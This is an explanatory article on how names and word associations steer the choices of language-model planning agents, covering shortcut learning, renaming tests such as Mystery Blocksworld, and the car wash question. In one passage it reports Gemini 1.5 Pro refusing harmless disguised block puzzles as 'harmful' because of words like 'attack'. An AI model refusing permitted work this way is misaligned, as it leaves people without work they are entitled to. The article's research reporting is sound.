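# How word associations steer the decisions of language-model planning agents

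## What it means for an agent to decide by word association

A planning agent is a language model that chooses a sequence of actions toward a goal and passes them to software or a robot to carry out. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next, which it learns to do from very large collections of writing. Companies and researchers use planning agents to edit code, manage calendars, search the web and control machines.

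A language-model agent knows its possible actions mainly through words. Each action has a name, usually a short description, and a list of the inputs it accepts. A conventional planning program treats the name as an arbitrary label and computes only with the action's required conditions and effects. A language model reads the name as language, and it has learned many word associations, which are links between words based on how they occur together, whether or not they matter to the task. The agent may therefore pick an action because its name resembles the goal rather than because the action would achieve it. The action with the matching name is usually also the right one, so this error is hard to detect without an experiment in which they are different actions.

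### From request to action

*Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), a paper on defending agents against tampered tool descriptions, formally describes the agent's working cycle. At step t the agent holds a state m_t, which summarises the conversation, its past actions and the results so far. The model reads m_t together with the descriptions of all visible tools and generates an action. The action is either a reply in ordinary language or a pair (κ_t, i_t), where κ_t is the chosen tool and i_t is its input. The software runs the tool and returns a result, the agent adds the result to its state, and the cycle starts again.

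*ComplexMCP* (2026), a test of agents with large sets of tools, describes agents as acting by generating text in a predefined format. An agent asks a program to act by writing a tool call, which is structured text containing the tool's name and its arguments. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained agents that write a query between a pair of search tags. The surrounding software then runs the search and appends the results.

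In a hypothetical case, a user tells an agent, "Cancel Thursday's budget meeting and make sure everyone invited knows." The agent has two calendar tools. As documented, `cancel_meeting` removes a meeting only from the caller's calendar and doesn't notify the other attendees, while `set_event_status` marks an event as confirmed, tentative or cancelled for all attendees and emails them the change. An agent deciding by word association might wrongly choose `cancel_meeting` because its name repeats two words of the request. The call would return a success message, but the other attendees wouldn't know about the cancellation and would still turn up on Thursday.

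The log of that failure would not prove that the name caused it, because the agent may have misread the documentation or missed the second half of the request.

### Shortcuts in earlier language models

Researchers first studied this problem in systems that labelled sentences. In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). To build large data sets for the task, developers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label.

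In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses without their premises. It still labelled 67% of one data set, SNLI, and about 53% of another, MultiNLI, correctly. Always choosing the most common label would have scored only 34 to 35%. The classifier could do this because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses tended to use different words for different labels, patterns that Gururangan and colleagues call annotation artifacts. When asked for a contradiction, workers often negated the premise, so "nobody" and "never" became associated with that label. When asked for an entailment, they replaced "dog" with "animal". The sample answer in SNLI's instructions contained "animals" and "outdoors", which probably primed them.

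Systems that saw the premise also benefited from these artifacts. The best of three scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the premise-blind classifier had labeled correctly and 72.7% on the rest. The second score is still far above chance, so the system had learned more than artifacts, although the harder items may also contain some.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) examined one rule a system might follow, which is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. The rule gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor", which entails "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one for "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words but doesn't entail that hypothesis. They counted 2,158 examples in MultiNLI's training data that supported the rule and 261 that contradicted it, so a system could do well by following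 it.

Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. It covers the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit within it. Each version gives the right answer on half of its templates and the wrong answer on the other half. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that are plausible in either role, so that a system could not succeed by guessing which event is more likely. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the training data in the relevant constructions.

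All four systems tested, including BERT, then a leading language model, were almost always right where the word-overlap rule worked. Where it failed, they mostly scored below 10%, while random guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. Crowd workers averaged 76%, and their accuracy hardly differed between the two kinds of item (75% and 77%), so word overlap probably didn't cause their errors.

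McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, which removed most of the failures except in a system that has no access to word order. Earlier tests had also found that BERT can track subjects and objects. BERT very likely had the information it needed, but its training had done little to make it use that information. An agent that picks the wrong tool even though the documentation is in its input could be failing for the same reason.

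*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects such cases from vision, language and game-playing into a general account. In one demonstration, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network learned to use position instead of shape, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once the positions changed. Both rules fit the training pictures perfectly, so the network could not have learned from them which rule its makers intended.

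A cue is any name, word, tag or number in the input that may influence the agent's choice. A spurious cue was correlated with the right choice in the training data but does not make the choice right. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue and fails when the cue no longer accompanies the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a system with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score equally well. This is sound advice for interpreting successes, but an odd failure does not by itself show that the system used a shortcut.

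Newer models make fewer of these mistakes, but BERT still makes them. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, trained BERT afresh and found average scores of roughly 1 to 10% on the HANS items where the rules mislead. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 without examples. GPT-4 got every misleading word-overlap item right, but only 73.5% of the misleading items with an unbroken stretch and 80% of those with a complete unit.

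The old artifacts also still help models answer test items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from the items, which leaves many of them unanswerable for a human reader. Systems that answer directly kept 36 to 72% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI but only 14 to 29% on ANLI, which has fewer such cues because its writers had tried to fool strong models. Memory of old test items does not explain the gap, since on 368 newly written items all eight language models kept more of their performance where the wording imitated MultiNLI's style than where the writers had avoided its cues. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept about as much on ANLI (38%) as on MultiNLI (43%), though that comparison rests on one model and 400 items per task.

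None of these systems did any planning. The studies give reason to expect shortcuts wherever training rewards them, and they provide methods for finding those shortcuts, but they do not measure how often an agent picks the wrong tool.

### When a name is good evidence

The programmer who wrote `cancel_meeting` presumably named it after what it does. Names carry information, and an agent with twenty undocumented tools has little else to go on, so letting names influence its choices is not in itself a fault.

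Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, argue that models give the names in computer code disproportionate weight, following a name even when the visible code contradicts it. They renamed functions and variables consistently, so that each program behaved exactly as before, first with placeholders such as `func0` and `var1` and then with names borrowed from an unrelated program. The models generally did worse at each step, and with borrowed names their output often shifted toward the meanings of those names. Names mattered less in a control task where the nearby code was enough to settle the answer. Shen and colleagues do not conclude that models should ignore names. The larger models they tested, such as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, are old by now, so their measurements are likely to become outdated sooner than their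 distinction between using names and relying on them too much.

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguish features more finely, using two quantities from the theory of causation. For an example with a given feature and label, the probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example that lacks it and has another label would produce the given label. In a film review, "Spielberg" scores low on both, since replacing the name doesn't change the verdict. The word "not" is often necessary but seldom sufficient, and a model that ignored it would perform worse.

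By this measure, a tool's name is like "Spielberg" if the documentation is complete, because renaming the tool doesn't change which tool is right. The word "everyone" in the user's request is like "not", because without it the other tool might be suitable. It is therefore appropriate for a choice to depend on a word when the word states part of the task.

Some researchers have proposed a stricter rule that counts every simple correlation between a single feature and a label as spurious. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) examines this proposal and describes spurious correlations as features that are useful in the training data but unreliable in general. The proposed rule would be too strict for agents because it would forbid sensible guesses among undocumented tools.

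An agent relies unduly on a name when it has better evidence against what the name suggests, such as documentation or an earlier error message, or could get such evidence by looking. Agents seem to look rarely. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that agents change the state of the world far more often than they inspect it, and that most failed runs ended when the agent attempted an action whose preconditions did not hold. These findings could mean that agents act on appearances, but they fit equally well with agents losing track of the state for reasons unrelated to names.

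### Changing the words, changing the facts

The renaming test gives an agent the same problem with the names changed and checks whether its decision changes. The idea is older than language models. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised programs whose apparent knowledge lay in suggestive English labels. As Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* recounts, he advised programmers to rename a node such as STATE-OF-MIND to G1073 and see whether they still admired the system. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a routine check for language software, called the invariance test. When one place name was swapped for another in messages to airlines, Google's commercial sentiment service failed in 20.8% of cases. The best-known version for planning is Mystery Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle with its vocabulary replaced. A related test adds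 a word that should make no difference. It is used to study semantic leakage, which is the undue influence of an unrelated word's meaning on what a model writes.

The paired test keeps the telltale words but changes one relevant fact so that the right decision changes too, and it scores the two versions together. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, built such groups for ten data sets by making small edits that preserve the telltale wording and usually reverse the answer. Scoring the versions together helps because a single right answer doesn't show why the model chose it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model may choose correctly because it registered a constraint or because it always favours the cautious option. Their selectivity score measures how much the choice changes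 when the constraint is removed.

Both tests apply to the calendar example. The table shows three imaginary agents: one chooses tools by their names, one chooses by the documentation, and one always calls the second tool in the list.

| Version | Right call | Goes by names | Goes by documentation | Always calls the second tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | `set_event_status` | wrong | right | right |
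| Neutral names, `tool_1` and `tool_2` | `tool_2` | can only guess | right | right |
| Original names, each with the other's description | `cancel_meeting` | right | right | wrong |

If renaming changes an agent's choice, the words contributed to that choice. This conclusion holds only if the experimenter ran each version many times, because models usually sample their output and can give different answers to the same prompt. Even then, the result does not show how the words affected the choice. The association may have acted directly, or the model may have reasoned explicitly from the name to a likely function. Strange names can also make a long problem harder to follow without favoring any particular choice. Misleading names, such as those Shen and colleagues borrowed from other programs, help rule out mere confusion, which would not push the output toward one specific wrong meaning.

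An agent that makes the same choice after its options are renamed hasn't necessarily read them, because an agent that always calls the second tool would also pass this test.

The paired test catches that agent, but its result also depends on the edit. To reverse the right answer while keeping the cue, the experimenter has to change something else, and the model may fail because of the new material. Joshi and colleagues reported that RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, got 56.2% right on the HANS items where word overlap misleads, but 93.6% on high-overlap MultiNLI items that also lacked entailment. BERT got 12.9% and 82.5%. HANS relies on constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive and sentences that open with "probably", so some of the well-known drop in accuracy on HANS may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on word overlap.

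Passing a paired test is also weak evidence. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that their sets have only negative predictive power, meaning they can show that a model departs from the correct rule but not that it follows the rule, because nobody can write out every nearby case.

Both tests treat the model as a function from input to output. Li and colleagues use "right for the wrong reason" as shorthand for a correct answer that does not hold up on its counterpart, and they state that they make no claim about internal computation. "Deciding by word association" should be read the same way when the evidence is behavioural. A renaming test can establish that a word changed what the agent did while the facts stayed the same. It can't establish whether the model weighed the documentation and overruled it or never used it, because two agents could differ in this internally and still give identical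 answers on every version.

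## Planning problems with the names changed

Planning puzzles suit the renaming test because their rules list every action, when it is possible and everything it changes, so a solver doesn't need to know what the names mean. Most renaming tests of planning use Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a single hand rearranges blocks on a table into stacks.

### Blocksworld and PDDL

Researchers usually write such puzzles in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), using two files. The domain file contains the rules, and the task file lists the particular objects, the starting facts and the goal.

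PDDL represents facts with predicates, which are properties of objects or relations between them. In Blocksworld, `ontable` and `clear` describe one block, `on` relates two blocks, and `handempty` describes the hand. A block is clear if no other block rests on it and the hand isn't holding it.

Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it, and effects, which are facts that become true or false after it. This is the rule for picking up a block from the table:

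```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (ontable ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (clear ?x)) (not (ontable ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

The symbol `?x` stands for any block. Of the other three actions, `put-down` returns a held block to the table, `stack` places a held block on a clear one, and `unstack` lifts a clear block off the block beneath it.

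A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's preconditions hold when that action is taken and the goal holds at the end. A plan validator, a program that simulates the plan step by step, can check this without anyone having to judge whether the plan looks sensible.

### One problem in two vocabularies

Suppose there are three blocks, a, b and c. Blocks a and c are on the table, b is on c, and the goal is to have c on a. The hand can't pick up c until b is off it, so the shortest valid plan has four steps: unstack b from c, put down b, pick up c, and stack c on a.

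Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, published about 26,250 test prompts on planning, including disguised versions of Blocksworld. In one version, which researchers call Mystery Blocksworld, unrelated English words replace the names of the actions and predicates. The published substitutions are:

| Ordinary term | Disguised term |
|---|---|
| pick up | attack |
| put down | succumb |
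| stack | overcome |
| unstack | feast |
| on the table | planet |
| clear | province |
| hand is empty | harmony |
| holding | pain |
| on | craves |

The rule for picking up a block then looks like this:

```
(:action attack
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (province ?x) (planet ?x) (harmony))
  :effect (and (pain ?x)
               (not (province ?x)) (not (planet ?x)) (not (harmony))))
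```

In the disguised version of the three-block problem, the starting facts are planet a, planet c, b craves c, province a, province b and harmony. The goal is that c craves a. The same four steps solve it:

| Ordinary plan | Disguised plan | Facts the step needs | Facts it makes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| unstack b from c | feast b from c | b craves c, province b, harmony | pain b, province c |
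| put down b | succumb b | pain b | planet b, province b, harmony |
| pick up c | attack c | province c, planet c, harmony | pain c |
| stack c on a | overcome c from a | pain c, province a | c craves a, province c, harmony |

Any plan that is valid in one vocabulary is valid in the other, and a conventional planning program does the same computation on both versions. McDermott, the critic of suggestive labels, brought disguised puzzles into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs did not depend on the subject matter.

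PlanBench also includes a version that uses random strings as names, so "pick up" becomes `1jpkithdyjmlikck`. Random strings remove the help of familiar names without adding everyday meanings that could suggest a wrong action, as "feast" and "craves" could. Comparing the two versions is therefore more informative about word association than looking at either one alone.

When researchers write the puzzles in English, the disguise changes slightly more than the names. The ordinary prompt describes stacking a block "on top of" another and unstacking it "from on top of" another, whereas the disguised prompt uses "from" for both actions, which it renames "overcome" and "feast". It also leaves out the explanation of what "clear" means. Prompts written in PDDL don't have these extra differences.

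### From GPT-4 to o1-preview

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and checked its plans with a validator. The table shows how many it solved. In the "state tracking" row, the worked example lists the state before and after every action and explains why the action is possible.

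| Prompt | Ordinary words | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no worked example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| English, one worked example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| English, one example with state tracking | 214 | 54 | not reported |
| PDDL, no worked example | 106 | 3 | not reported |

Fifty people each tried one of the ordinary problems, and 39 found a valid plan. The study gives no human score for the disguised problems, so it is unclear how much harder the new names would have made them for people.

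Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes probably came from pattern matching, since reasoning should still work when the names change. The scores don't show which wrong actions GPT-4 chose, but the study's sample answers give some indication.

In one printed problem, block a is on b, d is on c, and the goal is to have c on a, which the disguised prompt writes as "object c craves object a". The plan should end by stacking c on a, written as "overcome c from a". With or without a worked example, GPT-4 instead ended its plan with "feast c from a", which means unstacking c from a. That action is possible only if c is already on a, and it would undo the goal. Feasting and craving go together in English, so the word "craves" may have drawn GPT-4 to "feast". When GPT-4 had a worked example and the names were random strings, it ended its plan for the same problem with the stacking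 action, although on the wrong blocks.

The two sample answers show what one would need to count to establish a pattern, but they are too few to establish one themselves, and both plans had already broken a rule at an earlier step.

A year later, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, ran the same 600 problems on newer models. Conventional language models had improved a good deal on the ordinary version but hardly at all on the one disguised with misleading words. Without a worked example, Llama 3.1 405B, the best of them, solved 376 ordinary problems and 5 disguised ones. No conventional model solved as many as 5% of the disguised problems, with or without a plain worked example. The comparison left out the state-tracking prompt, with which GPT-4 had solved 9%.

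By contrast, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that generated a long stretch of working before its answer, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% with misleading words and 37.3% with random strings. The random-string prompts were in PDDL and the others were in English. Earlier models had generally done worse with PDDL, so the change of format may explain some of the drop from 52.8% to 37.3%.

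Changing the names also made o1-preview slower. It averaged about 40 seconds on ordinary problems, 83 seconds when the new names were misleading words and 111 seconds when they were random strings. In a separate run with random strings, it wrongly classified 11.5% of solvable problems as impossible.

Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score on Mystery Blocksworld because it refused to answer, on the grounds that answering would be harmful. It had attempted the ordinary versions of the same problems. Words such as "attack" and "pain" probably triggered the refusal, though Valmeekam and colleagues did not test them one by one. Renaming changed the model's behavior in a way that fits the new words' meanings, but the model refused the whole task rather than choosing one action over another.

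### Larger problems and newer models

These problems are small, and the wording of Mystery Blocksworld has been public since 2022, so later models may have seen it in training. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the planning competition. The domains include Blocksworld, delivering packages, running an elevator, pushing boxes to marked squares and making sandwiches for children with allergies. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some tasks need plans of more than 1,000 steps.

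Each model received the two PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and could not run any software. A validator checked every plan. For the obfuscated version, Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names of actions, predicates and objects with random strings. They also ran three conventional planners for up to 30 minutes per task. Scorpion Maidu did best of the three.

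| Solver | Ordinary names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Every model that solved any tasks did worse when random strings replaced the names, so all of these models had benefited from the original names, though to widely varying degrees. With random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many tasks as a prize-winning planner, and far more than GPT-5 did.

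Small differences should be read with caution because each model attempted each task only once. In some domains, models did better with random strings. Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 Blocksworld tasks instead of 35, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 41 tasks instead of 31 in a domain about collecting spanners. Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall loss of 14 tasks could be partly due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for GPT-5's results, since it lost 53 tasks overall and did worse in all eight domains.

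Gemini 3.1 Pro also used many more reasoning tokens on the obfuscated tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. Reasoning tokens are the pieces of text that a model generates as working before it answers. This extra computation made up for some of the loss, so the score understates how much the names had been helping. An agent with a lower token limit might lose more.

Corrêa and colleagues also read Gemini's reasoning and found that it often identified the puzzle despite the random strings. For example, it might have inferred from rules about pushing boxes around a grid that the puzzle was Sokoban. This happened consistently in Blocksworld, Sokoban, the package-delivery domain and a floor-painting domain. Gemini could then have used what it had learned about those puzzles in training.

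Gemini 3.1 Pro never identified the other four domains, yet it lost only 4, 1, 1 and 1 tasks there. That is seven in total, the same number it lost across the four domains it recognised. Recognition therefore doesn't explain why the model did so well. If recognition had been the main reason, the losses should have been concentrated in the domains the model failed to identify.

Other results on recent models are mixed. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro still performed well on obfuscated problems and took this as strong evidence that the model reasons about their structure. *EvoPlan* (2026), a paper on robot planning, reproduces results in which Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller and older model, solved 18% of ordinary Blocksworld problems, 1% with misleading words and none with random strings. Models in the same family can clearly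 differ a lot in how much they depend on familiar words.

### Renaming a few words at a time

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the action and predicate names with meaningless ones. The objects, rules and shortest plans stayed the same. The model was Qwen 2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024.

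| Share of names replaced | Problems solved, out of 40 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 67.5% |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% |
| 100% | 16 | 40.0% |

Qwen attempted every problem. Its extra failures were plans with malformed actions or actions whose preconditions did not hold. Debnath and colleagues can attribute the overall fall to the vocabulary because the same problems appear at every level. However, 40 problems are too few to show whether changing each additional quarter of the names has an equal effect.

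In their appendix, however, the same model solved 30% of a set of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 35% of a set of fully disguised ones. The two sets contained different problems, so this comparison is weaker than the step-by-step experiment. Still, Debnath and colleagues have no explanation for the discrepancy, and the 27.5-point fall is best treated as a rough estimate.

Debnath and colleagues begin by stating that language models perform poorly on classical planning, but Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the best ones may finally be able to plan. The difficulty of the problems doesn't explain the disagreement, since Corrêa and colleagues set far harder tasks.

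The choice of models and how much they could write while solving the problems explain much more. Debnath and colleagues allowed Qwen at most 2,048 tokens of output and told it to return only the final plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro could generate more than thirty times as much, mostly to work through the problem. Debnath and colleagues say they lacked the resources to test the leading closed models and make no claim about them. Their general description of language models rests mostly on studies from 2022 to 2025.

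Renaming had similar effects in the two papers. Qwen lost 11 of its 27 successes, or 41%, almost exactly the proportion that DeepSeek-R1 lost in the other study. Corrêa and colleagues also found that a stronger model can lose much less.

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a more general reason why planning studies disagree. They gave open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions on eight planning skills and analysed which questions the same models tended to get right. Two separate abilities fit the answers better than a single ability did. The first is working out whether an action is possible and what it changes. The second is working out which situations can be reached at all and which facts must be true at some point in every successful plan. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability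 but barely affected the second.

Huang and colleagues did not rename anything, but the errors that renaming caused in Qwen included choosing actions that were not possible. Judging whether an action is possible is part of the ability that improves with scale and longer reasoning, which may partly explain why the newest reasoning models lose less performance when names are changed.

### Changed examples in a household game

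In Blocksworld tests, the model has to write a complete plan at once, whereas a planning agent usually acts, reads the result and acts again. Many such agents use a method called ReAct, in which the prompt contains worked examples that alternate between short written thoughts and actions. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested how much those examples matter in AlfWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks such as putting a spray bottle on a toilet.

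The standard prompt has two examples of the same type of task the agent must do. In one variation, Verma and colleagues replaced object and place names in the examples with synonyms, changing "fridge" to "refrigerator", "cabinet" to "cupboard" and "spraybottle" to "aerosolbottle". The agent's own task and the game kept the original words. In other variations, one or both examples showed a different type of household task. The table gives success rates in percent.

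| Model | Standard examples | Synonyms in the examples | One example of another task | Both examples of another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6 | 1.6 | 28.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7 | 47.6 | 17.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 13.3 | 16.6 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 6.6 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo performed far worse with the synonyms, but GPT-3.5-Instruct did not. Verma and colleagues ran only 60 games per condition for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so the drops in the synonym column amount to six and four games, respectively. Those drops are weak evidence that synonyms affect either model's performance.

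This is also not a clean renaming test, because the game accepts only its own vocabulary. An agent that copied "cupboard" from the examples would get no response even if it had chosen the right place to look. GPT-3.5-Turbo may have been copying words from the examples instead of using those in the current game. That would be an undue influence of wording on action, but a different one from picking an action because its name resembles the goal.

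In the last column, where the prompt had two examples of another task, every model's success rate fell below 7%, even though the game, its rules and most of the actions were the same. In a further experiment, GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put away one object and the task was to put away two. These agents depended heavily on examples that closely resembled the task. The thoughts in the examples mattered less. When Verma and colleagues replaced them with a stock phrase unrelated to the task, GPT-4 did somewhat better and GPT-3.5-Turbo about the same, although Claude 3 Opus's success rate fell from 56.6% to 30%.

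The later journal version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and reached the same conclusion about the resemblance between examples and task. The 2024 experiments show that an agent can fail because of the wording or choice of its examples, but they used models that are now well out of date, so they are a poor guide to how often current agents fail this way.

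### Missing help or no planning?

People commonly interpret a lower score on renamed problems in one of two ways. One is that familiar names make planning easier for the model. The other is that the model never planned and only reproduced word sequences that usually follow a description of blocks.

In support of the second view, Valmeekam and colleagues point out that renaming doesn't change the problem or affect a conventional planner. GPT-4's successes fell from 210 to 1, which is hard to call a mere inconvenience. Even the 26 problems it solved with a worked example may overstate its ability, because in the printed sample the example and the new problem need the same four actions in the same order. An agent could succeed by copying the sequence and substituting the right objects.

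But a conventional planner is a demanding standard, because it can store any label without error, whereas a language model has to keep track of nine new terms in a long text. The name "pick up" is a reminder that the hand must be empty before the action and will be full afterwards, while "attack" gives no such reminder. People would presumably make more mistakes with the disguised rules too, but we wouldn't conclude that they can't plan.

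The two views lead to different predictions. If renaming only removes the help that familiar names give, a capable model should recover much of its lost performance when it gets more time or the original names. If the model can't plan, its score should stay near zero on renamed problems, however well it does on ordinary ones.

*Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) tested what happens when a model recovers the names. On one set of obfuscated problems, OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded 60% of the time. After the researchers asked it to translate the strange names back into meaningful ones, it succeeded 98% of the time. It evidently could solve nearly all of these problems but often failed to when the names were unfamiliar. However, the recovered names may also have helped it recall solutions from training, so the experiment doesn't show that it planned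 from the rules alone.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are stronger evidence of planning from rules. It produced 231 validated plans for tasks written in random strings, including 134 in domains that it never recognised. A model that only continued familiar phrases about blocks or elevators could not have done this. The claim that current reasoning models don't plan at all is no longer tenable, and they seem to lose points on renamed problems because they no longer have the help of familiar words. GPT-4's scores on these problems are so low that it is still unclear whether it plans at all.

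A third explanation is that models choose an action because its name resembles the goal, but the overall scores give this little support. If misleading words pulled models strongly toward wrong actions, they should do more damage than random strings, but they usually did less. With one worked example, GPT-4 solved 26 problems with misleading words and 12 with random strings. o1-preview also did better with misleading words, though its prompts differed. Random strings cause their own difficulty because they are long and hard to tell apart, and this could hide a modest pull from the misleading words.

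One result points in the other direction. When *EvoPlan* used Qwen3-32B to propose and repair plans, the misleading words were the hardest vocabulary and lengthened the model's reasoning, so *EvoPlan* needed a larger budget to catch up with a competing method. This could be because the model had to keep setting aside the everyday meanings of "attack" and "feast", or simply because the text was confusing.

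Counting valid plans can't distinguish between these explanations because it treats every failure alike. A researcher would have to record which wrong action the model chose and check whether its name matched the goal, as "feast" matched "craves" in GPT-4's two plans. A more direct method would be to swap the names, as in the calendar example, so that the rule for stacking is called `unstack` and the rule for unstacking is called `stack`. Experiments with renamed tools do something similar.

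## The car wash question

The files that define a planning puzzle list every precondition, but people who ask for help in everyday language usually leave preconditions out because they expect the listener to supply them. On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin posted a question that depends on an unstated precondition. He told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked, "Should I walk or drive?" As Jo (2026) recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. But the car has to be at the car wash, so he should drive.

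The car wash question is related to word association but is not a clear example of it, because the main cue is the short distance rather than a name. Neither "walk" nor "drive" resembles the goal, and "wash my car" has, if anything, more to do with driving. In both word association and the car wash question, the model follows a cue in the text that usually goes with the right choice and misses a condition that makes that choice wrong this time. The chatbots were only giving advice, but an agent that plans errands could make the same mistake.

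### 53 models and 10,000 people

The question spread quickly. Sceptics took the answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent, according to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, tested the question more systematically for Opper, a company that gives customers access to many models through one service. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single run, 42 of the 53 chose to walk. Over ten runs each, five models (Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three Gemini models) were right every time, 33 were never right and the other 15 varied.

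The wrong answers mostly cited the short distance, the fuel saved and the environment. Some of the right answers were no better reasoned. The first answer from Perplexity's Sonar was to drive, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. Its answers in all ten repeat runs used the same argument but concluded that the user should walk.

Wunderlich also had a polling company put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose to drive. Some of the others may have clicked without thinking. Even so, it's hard to treat one wrong answer as proof that a model doesn't understand cars without concluding the same about more than a quarter of the respondents. Wunderlich compares the poll result with GPT-5's, which was right in seven of ten runs, but the GPT-5 figure reflects how much one model varies from run to run, while the poll reflects how much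 people differ from each other.

### Varying the distance

To find out whether the distance was responsible, Li and colleagues changed it while keeping the rest of the question the same. They measured each model's preference with the score

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each answer. A positive score favours walking. A score of 2.2, for example, means that the model considers "walk" about nine times as likely as "drive". They read these probabilities off directly, before the model could write any reasoning, so the score captures its immediate preference.

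The experiment used 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for a trip to a car wash and a trip to a coffee shop. For the coffee shop, a sensible curve starts high and falls as the walk gets longer. For the car wash, distance shouldn't matter, so a model that understood the task would favour driving at every distance, producing a flat curve below zero.

None of the seven open-weight models produced a flat curve. Needing the car shifted their preference toward driving, but it still depended heavily on distance. The first version of the paper, which covered six of these models, reports that they didn't favour driving until the car wash was about 800 metres to 3 kilometres away, depending on the model. The average shift between the two curves ranged from 1.9 points for GPT-OSS-20B to 13.4 for Qwen3.5-27B. That version described the models' rule as "approximately context-independent",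 which is too strong, since a shift of 13.4 points is a very large change in the odds. Even with that shift, Qwen3.5-27B favoured walking by 2.4 points when the car wash was 10 metres away.

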